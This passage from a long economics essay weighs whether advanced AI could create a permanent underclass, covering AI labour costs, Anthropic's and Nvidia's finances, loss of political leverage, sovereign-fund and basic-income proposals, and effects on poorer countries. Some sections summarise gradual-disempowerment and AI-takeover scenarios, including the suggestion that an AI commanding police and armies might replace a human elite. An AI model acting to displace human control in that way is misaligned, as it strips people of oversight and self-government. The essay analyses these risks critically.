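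The cost of starting a company falls too. Ten employees at $40 an hour cost $800,000 a year, while the same hours of AI work cost $40,000, which many people with a good salary or a small loan could afford. Goldstein and Salib think AI might favour small companies for this reason. A founder who succeeded would acquire capital, so premise 3 would be false for her. But anyone else with $40,000 could start the same company. To stay profitable, her company would need something that competitors can't buy for $2 an hour, such as a licence, a good location or customers' trust.

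Anish Acharya, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismisses the fear of a permanent underclass in the Lenny's Newsletter interview *Why companies are becoming a series of loops*. He thinks opportunities are growing and that the tools are available to far more people than in earlier technology booms. In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, George (2026) makes the same firm's case in economic terms. He calls the fear a new version of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so whatever a machine does leaves less for people.

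Andreessen Horowitz makes money when AI companies succeed and could lose money if public fear led to heavy taxes or regulation. This is a reason to check its partners' arguments carefully, but not to reject them. Acharya gives a reasonable account of 2026, when people could buy nearly the same AI as large companies and several developers were competing to sell it. George is right that people will always want new things, but if AI can supply each new thing for $2 an hour, meeting those wants will create very few jobs that pay a living wage. Neither Acharya nor George answers the ownership argument for a world where premise 1 is true.

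### Things that stay expensive

Some prices may not fall at all. Graylin uses the standard example of Baumol's cost disease, a string quartet that takes four musicians 40 minutes to play, just as it did in 1800. As other workers become more productive and earn more, musicians' pay has to rise to keep them from leaving, so concerts become more expensive compared with other things. Much the same happens in nursing and childcare. Graylin expects people who lose their jobs to AI to move into these services and make them cheaper. That would help patients and parents, but only by lowering the pay of nurses and childcare workers.

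Housing is a bigger problem for people without capital, because land in popular places is limited. Suppose cheaper goods leave every household in a city with an extra $1,000 a month. If nobody builds more homes, people will spend some of that money outbidding one another for the existing ones, and landlords will get part of the savings from competition between AI developers. Robots could make building cheaper, and people who no longer needed to live near a job might leave expensive cities. But where building land is scarce or planning rules are strict, tenants who had lost their wages would have to compete for homes with people who still had an income.

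Cheap AI also increases the advantage of people who can afford to run a lot of it. Before AI, a person without capital could work about 2,000 hours a year, while someone with $4 million could hire 100,000 hours of work at $40 an hour, or 50 times as many. If AI does the same work for $2 an hour, $4 million buys 2 million hours, or 1,000 times as many. Both people can buy work at the lower price, but the one with $4 million can now start hundreds of projects and keep those that succeed. This matters most when they compete for something scarce, such as a customer, a patent or a plot of land.

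### Who has kept the gains so far

Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence of how much of its revenue a leading developer keeps. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. Between July and September 2026, the company took in $16.96 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive computing power rented on short contracts and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

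Anthropic's net loss is much larger, but most of it was an accounting charge. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which the charge made up $94 billion. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders can exchange for shares, and it recorded the charge because those shares had become far more valuable, which was a gain for the noteholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

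Anthropic charges much more for its models than it spends running them. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, reports a margin of 80 percent before the cost of training. At that margin, if running a model for an hour costs $2, customers pay about $10. That is far more than the $2 competing sellers would charge in the example, although prices also have to cover training.

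Much of the difference goes to computing power for research and training. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure together cost 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A year earlier, they cost about twice its revenue. Some of the suppliers are also shareholders or lenders, so they gain both from Anthropic's spending and from any rise in its value.

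Customers are also gaining from competition. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices for new models and discounts for large customers reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The accounts cannot show how much more customers would have been willing to pay, and national statistics also miss most of this surplus. Graylin cites GDP-B, a measure intended to include it. By that measure, better smartphone cameras alone added about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth.

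Anthropic has also committed to pay its suppliers $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Four quarters like the third would bring in about $68 billion, so its revenue has to keep growing just to pay the next year's bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. He thinks Anthropic will manage this easily if it keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand is close to its limit.

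Nvidia is far more profitable than Anthropic. It made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Sales to data centres made up $107.6 billion of that revenue. Nvidia's profit was almost four times Anthropic's total revenue for a nearly identical period. Nvidia made about 56 cents of profit per dollar of revenue, compared with 15 cents for Anthropic by Anthropic's own preferred measure, which leaves out staff shares and the donation charge.

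The 2026 figures therefore resemble the case of scarce chips more than either of the others. Patel notes that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although much better chips had since come out. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a forecast that AI chips will use 90 percent of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced production processes in 2027, up from 9 percent in 2025. They think TSMC and Nvidia could charge more but prefer to help the market grow. If so, companies with long-term contracts keep part of the gain from scarcity. This fits Anthropic's accounts, which show that it pays much more for compute on short contracts than on long ones.

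These profits may not last, because AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia. If chips became plentiful, the price in the example would fall from $15 toward $2. Buyers would save up to $13 more an hour, and the most a person could charge for the same task would fall by the same amount. Base pay has hardly changed even in the jobs most exposed to AI, so this limit doesn't yet seem to be holding down most people's wages.

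Until then, the $13 goes to the owners of chip companies and data centres. Most of these companies are publicly traded, so anyone with an index fund gets a little of it. But if ownership of these companies resembled ownership of American shares in general, the richest 1 percent of households would receive about $7 of the $13, and the poorer half would share 13 cents.

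## What political power people keep when their work is not needed

Premise 4 is that governments will never tax the owners of machines to support people who no longer earn wages, or will start and later stop. People who expect this usually argue that ordinary people would lose their economic leverage. If machines did the work and fought the wars, and taxes on the machines' owners paid for the state, rulers and employers would lose many of their selfish reasons to treat ordinary people tolerably well.

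### Why the powerful have needed everyone else

A strike works because it costs the employer money. If a port earns $5 million a day, its owner would pay almost that much to shorten a dockers' strike by a day. Once the cranes can operate without dockers, even a year-long strike would cost the owner nothing.

States have depended on people in similar ways. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more inclusive. Needing skilled workers gave states a reason to build schools, and needing a motivated mass army gave them a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on human police officers, who can refuse orders to shoot.

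*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives a much older example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite held most of the power. When smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm much of the population, and power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Other things changed over those centuries too, but the example suggests that technology can both give people leverage and take it away.

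Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money and can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. Suppose schooling costs the state $100,000 per child and raises lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the state gets back $150,000, so it gains even if its leaders care nothing for children. If AI did all the work more cheaply, schooling would add nothing to earnings and the state would lose its $100,000. It would then pay for schools only if voters insisted, if it feared a revolt, or if its leaders thought education worthwhile.

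### Oil states

Drago and Laine compare this future to countries that live on oil or minerals. Such countries have tended to be poorer and worse governed than their resources would suggest, which economists call the resource curse. A government funded by oil or minerals has less reason to educate people or to ask for their consent to taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials and knows the oil will run out. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75 percent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies rose toward that share elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

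Yet oil states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two autocracies.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person per year, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 | just over $8,000 |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

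Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what rulers feared. In the early 1970s, Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and welfare spending helped keep the rest of the population on his side. Omanis therefore gained from the threat they posed, even though the state didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with advanced AI, which could find rebels early and fight them with cheap autonomous drones. They add that a ruler who buys peace with welfare can return to repression later.

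Norway did better without a rebellion. It put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's richest and most democratic countries. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, notes that resource-rich countries grew more slowly on average over four decades, but finds the variation among them more interesting, writing that "for every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana". A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds Australia, Canada and Chile to the successes and credits economic freedom.

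Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for the United States and other established democracies. However, oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norway never stopped needing its people to work, so its example does not show what a democracy would do if it no longer needed them to.

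Kuwait and Qatar come closer to that situation. Oil and gas pay for most of what their governments do, and citizens live comfortably with little say in who rules them. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work and receive far fewer benefits. If AI had the same political effects, people without capital could be well fed and still depend on a government they couldn't remove. That government might also treat some of them as outsiders and give them less.

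### Losing influence by degrees

Drago and Laine mostly describe rulers and companies that stop investing in people because it no longer pays. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, this can happen without anyone wanting it. People now influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because both need human workers. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that let AI decide, and governments that insist on them fall behind their rivals. Politicians start by asking AI for advice and end up relying on it to draft and interpret laws, and elections continue but decide less and less.

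Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make people depend heavily on the state instead of on employers. Governments that rely on citizens' taxes have needed their cooperation, but a government that provides their income has leverage over them. An official who wants to silence a critic might only have to stop a payment.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include many processes that reinforce people's loss of influence but hardly any that resist it. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect, as when bank customers who fear a collapse cause one by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of becoming useless could therefore produce mass movements, bans and political conflict before AI had replaced most workers.

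Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and governments to use AI to predict and prevent unrest. Jedlička's objection makes an unopposed decline hard to believe, but it would still be uncertain who would win the conflict, and that would depend a good deal on when it happened. A general strike in 2027 could stop an economy, while a strike after full automation might have no noticeable effect on it.

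### Acting before the leverage is gone

Sun calls the production of an underclass "a policy choice". That is true as long as the people at risk can influence policy, as they can today. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that the American government could tax or expropriate the leading AI laboratories, suppress automation, or even shut down AI development. Technology companies know this, so they have a reason to support milder measures that would calm voters.

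Sun's reporting from China suggests that even an undemocratic government may act to protect workers. Beijing sees unemployment partly as a threat to public order, and state-owned firms and government offices employ more people than they seem to need. Sun's aunt, who works for one such firm, told her that AI lets two people do the work of three but that she didn't expect layoffs. In a recent Beijing case, labour arbitrators ruled that firing someone because AI could do their job was illegal. As in Oman, people have some protection, but only as long as the government fears unrest.

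*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Séb Krier, proposes a decentralised way for people to keep their influence. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He imagines AI agents negotiating for individuals, so that thousands of people could settle disputes that are now too expensive to negotiate. The proposal draws on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining is cheap and rights are clear, people can reach an efficient deal no matter who holds those rights.

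Suppose a data centre's noise costs each of 1,000 households $500 a year, and quieter cooling would cost $200,000 a year. The cooling is worth buying, and the agents could arrange it in minutes. The data centre pays if the residents have a right to quiet, but if it has a right to make noise, the residents must pay $200 a year each, which those without an income can't afford. Krier's agents would help people make much better use of their rights, but a legislature or a court would still have to grant and enforce those rights.

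Voters might also see little reason to act early if wages kept rising until shortly before they collapsed, as in Korinek and Suh's illustration. Drago and Laine want to prolong the period in which people and AI work together, partly to give democracies time to react. They worry most about a society that notices the problem and automates fully within a single election cycle.

### Pensioners and welfare recipients

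Some groups already have political power without doing paid work. Pensioners can't strike, yet few politicians dare to cut their incomes. In the 2024 American presidential election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. In 2005, President George W. Bush failed to persuade Congress to replace part of Social Security, the public pension, with private accounts, although his party controlled both chambers. Britain raises its state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 percent.

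Working-age people on welfare have done much worse. In 1996 the United States ended poor families' legal entitlement to cash assistance and set a five-year lifetime limit on most federally funded aid. The recipients could vote too, but they made up less than 5 percent of the population, and many other voters thought they should be working.

People who lost their jobs to AI would be more like pensioners in some respects. There would be many of them, and it would be hard to blame them for not working when nobody could find work. But pensioners can also say that they paid for their pensions, and most younger voters expect to need a pension themselves. Former workers could say that they had paid too, but that argument would last only a generation or so, because their grandchildren would never have worked or paid tax on a wage.

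The example of pensioners therefore counts against a simple version of premise 4, in which people lose their political power as soon as they stop being useful. Votes can protect a large group that produces nothing for the market. However, pensioners vote in countries whose governments still need most other adults to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and army. Nobody knows whether elections would stay free if the government needed hardly anyone. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under human-level AI as a tail risk (unlikely but very bad) and thinks AI might also bring unprecedented freedom.

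### Would owning capital protect anyone?

If people without work could lose their political power, people who live on investments might too. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the blogger Fernando Borretti argues that they would. He assumes that AI does all work better and more cheaply than people. Machines would then run the companies, and shareholders would contribute nothing. The state, which enforces property rights, could instruct the machines directly.

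In a serious war, Borretti expects the state to seize whatever factories it wants. Governments today have good reason to respect property, because people work and invest less if they expect to lose the results. An obedient AI would keep working no matter who owned it, so the state could confiscate a company without losing output. Politicians and generals would then lose their power too, because countries that waited for a sleeping president to approve each decision would lose to countries that let AI decide. Eventually human leaders would have only ceremonial roles.

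Borretti thinks the rich have little political power because they don't command an army, and says this is where he disagrees with most readers. But wealthy people already fund campaigns, own media companies and employ former officials, and many legislators own shares themselves. War also doesn't always lead to confiscation. The American government took control of the railways during the First World War, paid the owners for their use, and returned them in 1920.

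The confiscation argument also depends on whose instructions the machines follow. Borretti assumes that the AI running a weapons company would take orders from a new board of generals. If it kept following the old owners' instructions, seizing the company could be slow and difficult. His last step is weaker still, because a person can set an objective in advance and let a machine make the split-second decisions. Competing countries could also agree to keep people in charge of some decisions, though each would need a way to check that its rivals complied. Still, Borretti corrects an important mistake in the countdown. An engineer who buys shares before the deadline owns a legal claim, and its value depends on the state's willingness to enforce it.

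Others compare today's rich to the senators of ancient Rome. The senators' slave-run estates outcompeted small farmers, many of whom fell into debt and became tenants. In the fourth century, emperors bound many tenants to the land by law. The landowners had something like a permanent underclass, but they relied on soldiers to keep it in place. Soldiers made and removed emperors, Germanic commanders took over much of the West, and by the eighth century the senators had disappeared as a ruling class there. If a wealthy elite relied on AI for its police and army, the AI, or whoever commanded it, might replace that elite in the same way.

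This comparison is less frightening for the rich than it first appears. Roman senators stayed wealthy for centuries, and some of their descendants in Gaul became bishops and landowners under the new rulers. Someone who wants a good life for herself and her grandchildren would be satisfied with that. The comparison is also unpleasant for everyone else, because it shows that a lower class can outlast the elite above it. Many peasants remained tied to the land after the senators had gone.

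Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks people who fear a permanent underclass are worrying about the wrong thing. He expects AI to lead to either annihilation or almost unlimited wealth, with only a small chance that a few oligarchs take everything. Even then, he writes, the less wealthy would be fine, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, and at worst they would each own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

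He is joking about the moon, but the arithmetic works. If the world economy grew to 1,000 times its present size, nearly all income came from capital, and the owners gave away 0.1 percent of that capital, the gift would earn as much each year as the whole world does today, or about $12,500 for each of 8 billion people. Most goods would probably be far cheaper too, though good land might not be.

Relying on donors is dangerous because a pledge is not a legal obligation, donors choose who receives their money, and if Borretti is right, they may lose it before they can give it away. Only people who really owned their moons, and could rent out or sell them, would be outside the underclass.

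### One developer or many

A government could tax one dominant developer more easily than many, because officials would have only one set of accounts to inspect. The American government can stop a leading developer's sales at short notice, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026, and it could also nationalise the company.

But a dominant developer could spend heavily on politics. If it made $1 trillion a year in profit, 1 percent of that would be $10 billion, compared with the roughly $15 billion spent on all campaigns in the 2024 American federal elections. The government, the army and the courts might also be afraid to punish the company if they all relied on its AI. If there were several suppliers, they could threaten to switch.

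Competing developers would have less profit to spend on lobbying, and each would have less reason to spend it. If a lobbying campaign cost $3 billion and saved the industry $10 billion in tax, a monopolist would pay for it. One of ten equal developers would save only $1 billion, so it would pay only if the others shared the cost. They could organise that through a trade association, and they would probably agree on some questions, such as whether to oppose a tax on all AI.

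Like other owners of capital, developers can also build in whichever country has the lowest taxes and weakest rules, so governments may compete to be lenient. A country with many customers can limit this by taxing AI sold there, since a developer can't avoid that tax by moving its computers.

Nationalising a monopolist would not necessarily make people safer. Drago and Laine oppose plans to put all advanced AI under one authority, because whoever ran that authority would control both the government and most of the economy. They recall that Lenin's followers promised their concentration of power would be temporary, and that Stalin then used it. They prefer to spread AI widely and reduce its dangers with better defences, such as screening DNA orders for sequences that someone could use to make a dangerous virus.

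### Income, public shares and private shares

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the American economy now produces. If the economy were ten times as large, the same payment would cost about 1 percent of what it produced. The main difficulty would then be political, because each new government could reduce the payment. Drago and Laine also fear that a country which taxed AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't.

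A public fund could instead own shares in AI companies. OpenAI's proposal of April 2026 relies on companies donating shares, and some people in the industry expect donations of 1 to 5 percent (Fortune, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders would require companies to give up shares. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 18 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give Americans a half stake in the biggest AI companies. He described it as a one-time 50 percent tax, "not on profits, but on stock" (Gizmodo). The government would receive voting shares.

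The idea is popular. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults, conducted from June 18 to 29. Verasight paraphrases the question as whether respondents supported proposed legislation that would require AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Some randomly chosen respondents saw a version that named Sanders.

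| | Support, Sanders not named | Support, Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

Landymore (2026), in *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry*, describes the 69 percent as a share of employees, but Verasight surveyed adults in general. Verasight reports a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample. If half the respondents saw each version of the question, the margin for each is about 4 points, so the overall drop in support when the question named Sanders could be chance. Support might also fall if opponents pointed out drawbacks, such as losses for pension funds that own AI shares. Even so, a majority this large makes it hard to argue that voters would refuse to share the gains.

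The amount the fund could pay would depend on the number of developers. Half of the $400 billion profit in Goldstein and Salib's competitive 2045, divided among 340 million Americans, is about $590 each. If one company took in the same $40 trillion of revenue and kept half as profit, the fund's share would be about $29,000 each. A fund that holds only AI developers would therefore work well as a remedy for a monopoly, but it would do little about the problem the ownership argument describes. To share the gains from a competitive market, it would also need to own chip makers, power companies and much else. Drago and Laine suggest stakes in highly automated companies generally, with a fixed percentage going directly to citizens.

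Schena (2026) cautions in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that a government fund would require many hard choices. One is how to regulate companies that the public half owns, since a safety rule that reduced their profits would also reduce the fund's income. Another is how to protect the payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but their right to vote did not stop the governor from cutting it by about half in 2016 to help close a budget deficit.

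Shares that people own in their own names would be harder for a government to take back. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* argues for an "AI homestead" policy to restore the path from earning wages to owning assets. It quotes Abraham Lincoln's 1859 description of a penniless beginner who works for wages until he can buy tools or land. But people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with the most valuable companies. A government could ban sales of the shares for some years, or let people spend only the dividends.

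### Would an income without work create an underclass?

City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, argued in May 2026 that these remedies could cause the problem they are meant to solve. Like George at Andreessen Horowitz, it expects people's endless wants to create new jobs, but it argues that a large AI-funded income would discourage people from looking for them. It says such an income would also support people who already don't work, among whom drug use and crime are more common. It notes that small trials of unconditional cash payments have tended to reduce work slightly, that larger programmes have larger effects, and that millions of single mothers took jobs after welfare reform.

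The objection assumes that there are jobs people could be discouraged from taking. If premise 1 is false, the objection deserves a serious answer, because a generous income could keep a 25-year-old from learning a trade that would have made her better off. If premise 1 is true, she has no such trade to learn, and City Journal's own remedies, which include retraining and removing rules that make workers expensive, would do very little for her.

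City Journal also uses "underclass" in its later American sense, for a group defined partly by its behaviour. Working-age people without jobs do have higher rates of illness and addiction on average, but these can cause unemployment as well as result from it. Pensioners and wealthy heirs live without working, and most do not turn to crime. Losing a job in a society that admires work also differs from growing up in one where hardly anyone has a job.

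The timing and form of support matter more than City Journal acknowledges. While most people can still earn a good wage, a large monthly payment might lead some of them to work and save less when saving is most useful. A modest grant of shares that people couldn't sell for several years would give them little reason to leave their jobs, and they would already own the shares if the jobs disappeared.

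## Countries without a leading AI developer

Senator Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, so a German or a Nigerian who lost her job to the same models would have no claim on it. A country could therefore share its gains from AI fairly among its own citizens and still leave people elsewhere with nothing. How much the rest of the world could lose depends partly on the way poor countries have become richer so far.

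### How poor countries catch up

In a poor country, many people produce little because they have few machines and use old methods, but the country can import better ones. If a seamstress sews 5 shirts a day by hand and 40 with an imported machine, a factory can pay her far more than she earned before and still sell shirts for less than a rich country's factories can. Economists call this catch-up growth, in which poor countries adopt inventions that already exist, whereas rich countries have to wait for new ones.

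*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes exporting cheap manufactured goods as the most successful development strategy of the past half-century. Advisers once told South Korea that its comparative advantage was in growing rice. It instead built factories that employed and trained people, earned foreign currency and paid taxes. Its companies then moved on to more complex products.

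Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, but that period seems too long. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Dev Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) finds that poorer countries have been catching up only since the mid-1990s, and slowly. According to the Center for Global Development, 65 percent of countries that were low-income in 1990 and 82 percent of those that were middle-income have since grown faster than the high-income average.

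Many countries have stopped catching up with richer ones since 2019. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) warns that developing economies outside China and India are heading for almost a lost decade, which it blames on a series of shocks, including the current energy crisis. AI threatens catch-up growth that is fairly recent in most of the world and has already faltered for other reasons.

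### Why replacing labour would end it

Korinek and Stiglitz model a poor country that owns no capital and lives by exporting what its workers make. With K for the world's capital and L for its labour, world output and the wage are

Y = K^α L^(1 − α)

wage = (1 − α)(K/L)^α

A labour-saving invention raises α, the share of income that goes to capital. Firms adopt it if there is more than one unit of capital per worker, in the model's units.

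| Capital per worker | α | World output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 3.16 | 1.58 |

With three units of capital per worker, the invention makes the world 20 percent richer and the exporting country 10 percent poorer. A rich country's government could tax the owners of capital and leave its workers better off, but the poor exporting country can't do this because the owners all live abroad, and there is no world government to tax them. With ten units per worker, there is enough capital for the invention to raise wages.

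As in Korinek and Suh's model, new capital can make the loss temporary, unless scarce land or minerals hold wages down.

Korinek and Stiglitz apply the same reasoning to inventions that reduce the need for natural resources. Nigeria, which exports mostly oil and gas, could be hurt by those inventions first. It has few export factories to lose, but it would also lose the chance to grow by exporting manufactured goods, as South Korea did.

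Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can fully replace labour, investors would no longer have a reason to build factories where workers are cheap, so each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Suppose one country is 20 times as rich as another. If the poorer one grows by 6 percent a year and the richer one by 2 percent, the gap closes in about 78 years. But if both get all their income from capital, earn the same return and reinvest the same share, the richer one stays 20 times as rich.

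Robot factories could still move to poor countries, since they could operate almost anywhere, but foreign owners would receive the profits and could build elsewhere if a government taxed them. Countries with useful natural resources might do better. American companies, for example, are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources account for only about a twentieth of the world's income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

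The World Bank is much more optimistic. Its announcement *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs at risk in developing economies, compared with 14.2 percent in rich ones, and could make another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies more productive. The bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives the example of a text-message tutoring system in Ghana that produced almost a year's worth of progress in mathematics for as little as $5 a student.

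These are good reasons for poor countries to use AI now, but they are of little use for predicting the effects of full automation. The estimates cover what generative AI can do to existing jobs, and many people in poor countries farm or do other physical work. The World Bank itself warns that AI could close off call-centre work and entry-level jobs in software and finance, which have been a way into the middle class. Counting today's jobs also leaves out those that foreign companies would otherwise have created later.

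### Leicht's permanent periphery

Anton Leicht, writing in Asterisk, accepts the premises of the underclass argument and considers the 193 countries that, by his count, have no leading developer to tax or regulate. He thinks Americans are relatively safe because they can vote for a government that has power over the developers. An accountant in Hamburg who loses her job to an American model has no vote in the country where the developer pays most of its taxes.

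Leicht also expects American developers and officials to favour American customers, because foreign rivals could copy a model by training on its answers, criminals could misuse it, and computing power may run short. The restrictions of 2026 have already shown how quickly foreigners can lose access. A country without access would still face attacks by criminals who use AI, and its exporters would have to compete with foreign companies that use it.

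But Leicht expects these countries to keep getting richer, at about the pace people have known since the Industrial Revolution, while the countries at the centre grow much faster. If two countries start with equal incomes and one grows by 2 percent a year and the other by 10 percent, after 30 years the slower one is 81 percent richer than it was but has only about a tenth of the other's income. Similarly, Britain was about four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times as rich by the end of the 20th century, although Indians had become richer too.

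Korinek and Stiglitz give a more severe warning, since in their model a country can become poorer in absolute terms. Leicht is concerned about power. A country with a tenth of its rival's income can't match it militarily and has little to offer in negotiations. Its people would also be outbid by richer foreigners for anything scarce.

Such a country would not necessarily contain a permanent underclass, because its people could still work and save. Leicht's picture of a fairly comfortable periphery depends on this, since he imagines governments keeping AI out of much of the economy while people go on making suits and machines or serving tourists. If premise 1 came true there as well, people without capital would be in an underclass, and their government would have much less to tax than the American government.

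### One supplier, a few suppliers or open models

The number of AI suppliers affects a country's customers, workers and government differently. Suppose German firms use AI for a billion hours of work a year that employees used to do for $40 an hour. The government collected 40 percent of those wages in tax, or $16 billion a year, and now taxes the firms' savings at 30 percent. In Lagos, a call-centre worker costs a British client $5 an hour. Running the AI costs $2 an hour for either job, and a supplier with market power can charge a different price for each.

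| | One foreign supplier | A few suppliers under one government | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to German firms, per hour | $39 | $15 | $2 |
| German firms' saving | $1 billion | $25 billion | $38 billion |
| German tax on the saving | $0.3 billion | $7.5 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Who can end access | The supplier or its government | Each supplier for its own models, the government for all | Nobody, for models already published |
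| Most the worker in Lagos can charge | Just under $5 | $2 to $5 | $2 |

The German government loses revenue in every case until the former employees find other work or it raises taxes, but it loses far less with open models. If competition made firms pass their savings on to customers, the government would have to tax spending instead.

Leicht's claim that these countries can't tax a leading developer is too strong for a large market like Germany. The single supplier earns $37 an hour above its costs, so it would still want to sell there if Germany taxed a quarter of the price, which would raise $9.75 billion a year. The supplier couldn't pass the tax on to German firms, because they won't pay more than $40 an hour. But the supplier's government might retaliate. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Nigeria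 has a smaller market and would find it harder to resist such pressure. Korinek and Stiglitz want international rules that would let countries tax digital companies where they do business.

Having a few American suppliers protects Germany against one company's price increase or bankruptcy but not against an American export control. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a policy of establishing global dominance through technology exports. A government with that aim has good reason to keep selling to foreign customers, but the more they rely on American AI, the more a threat to cut them off would frighten them.

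Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded. Small models can run on ordinary devices, but large ones need a lot of computing power. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, and the 24 poorest countries have less than 0.1 percent. Developers could also stop publishing new open-weight models. Leicht thought Chinese companies were starting to do so, though Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

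Open models solve much of the problem of access to AI, but they don't protect call-centre jobs in Lagos. A call centre there can run the same model as its British client, but the client can use that model to handle the calls itself and no longer needs the call centre. The call centre's workers would be better off if AI were expensive. Nigerian patients, pupils and small businesses would gain from the low price, but Nigeria would lose export income and need another way to pay for its imports.

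### Buying access or building national models

Leicht recommends that countries gain access to the best models by offering American developers what they lack. A country could provide sites, electricity and money for American-owned data centres in return for guaranteed use of those models. He thinks the United States would hesitate to break such an agreement because it would lose the use of computers its companies had already paid for. Countries with other leverage, such as military bases or important exports, might not need to build anything. He also suggests copying Denmark, where employers can dismiss people fairly easily but the unemployed receive generous temporary support and retraining.

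Hosting a data centre would give Nigeria some leverage, because it could threaten to seize it or shut it down, but an American government that considered a model dangerous might accept the loss. Nigeria would also have to find reliable electricity for the data centre when many of its own people lack it.

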